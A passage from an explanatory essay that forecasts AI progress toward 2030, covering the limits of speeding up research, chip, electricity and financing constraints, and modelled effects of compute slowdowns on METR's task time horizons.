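1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace of work if thinking takes half the time, or raise it tenfold if thinking takes 90%. 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to programmers, estimating that those who spend half their time coding would roughly double their output if AI made coding ten times faster.

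Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* accordingly predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced less than the digital parts by 2030. But the formula is too pessimistic if we assume the experiments are fixed. A better scientist chooses more informative experiments, runs more at once, and skips those a simulation can replace. Mathematics hardly needs experiments at all, which may partly explain why AI has advanced so quickly there.

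### What could slow AI around 2030

AI companies could run short of chips, electricity or money long before they reach any of these limits. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, though Kaplan's disclosure suggests that such estimates tend to be too high. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely.

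Chip production looks like the hardest of the three to speed up. TSMC in Taiwan makes all of the world's leading AI chips. For years it could increase their number by giving them capacity that had gone to mobile phones, but 80,000 Hours estimate that AI chips now take up about half of its most advanced production. After one more doubling, further growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If ASML's output allows chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029, and the chips themselves improve by 30% a year, computing power grows by

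1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56

or slightly more than 50% a year.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* reaches a similar conclusion. It forecasts that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, with yearly growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. These figures measure power, so computing would grow faster than they do if chips became more efficient. With Epoch's 40% yearly gain in efficiency, computing would grow about 1.75-fold in the slowest year.

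Electricity is a weaker constraint. 80,000 Hours calcul ​ates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales continue at their current level, and that ten times as many would need 40%. Grid connections are slow, and the International Energy Agency reports that orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, which has strained supply. But electricity is only a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies can afford two or three times the usual price. They have kept building so far, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

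Money may matter more. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share. Once they can no longer increase their share, maintaining fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year. Josh You thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

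Investors have not pulled back yet. An analysis of Anthropic's finances, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that without a transformative commercial success by about 2029, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until around 2050.

None of these obstacles is a law of physics. The 370 gigawatts forecast for 2031 would be about 0.0003% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. A shortage of lithography machines ends when ASML builds more of them, and a company can get around a slow grid connection by building its own power station. Economic limits also tend to slow growth gradually. You notes that even if spending stopped growing, the world's stock of AI chips would keep increasing for years.

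Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing too. If computing for both purposes grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast:

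growth in time horizon = constant × growth in computing

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models had the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute in a nearly straight line across about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The researchers don't consider this decisive.

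OpenAI projects that growth in its spending on computing will slow from about 2028. In a model that uses these projections, AI systems that succeed at month-long tasks 50% of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that succeed 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

Those dates already look too late, because the model started from a doubling time of seven months. At METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a month of work (about 167 hours) in less than ten months, reaching the milestone in autumn 2027, before the slowdown begins. This extrapolation isn't very secure, because in the task set that *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

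Time horizons have been growing about twice as fast as before without a matching jump in the growth of computing, which also counts against strict proportionality. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers were correct, probably explains much of the difference. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of spending. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now uses most of the training compute, so it can't grow much faster than the total any more. METR's November results showed no slowdown yet.

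If the proportional rule holds from here on, and growth in computing drops from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time becomes

3.6 months × log(4) / log(1.5) ≈ 12 months

How much this matters depends on when it happens. If the current trend lasted until the end of 2028, the time horizon would already exceed 3,000 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work.

The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over the research and keep improving algorithms without much more computing. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing for experiments, rather than the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Josephson and colleagues' results partly support that assumption, because the largest gains they found came from methods that help only when used with a lot of computing. But human researchers developed those methods, and nobody had yet seen what millions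 of AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.
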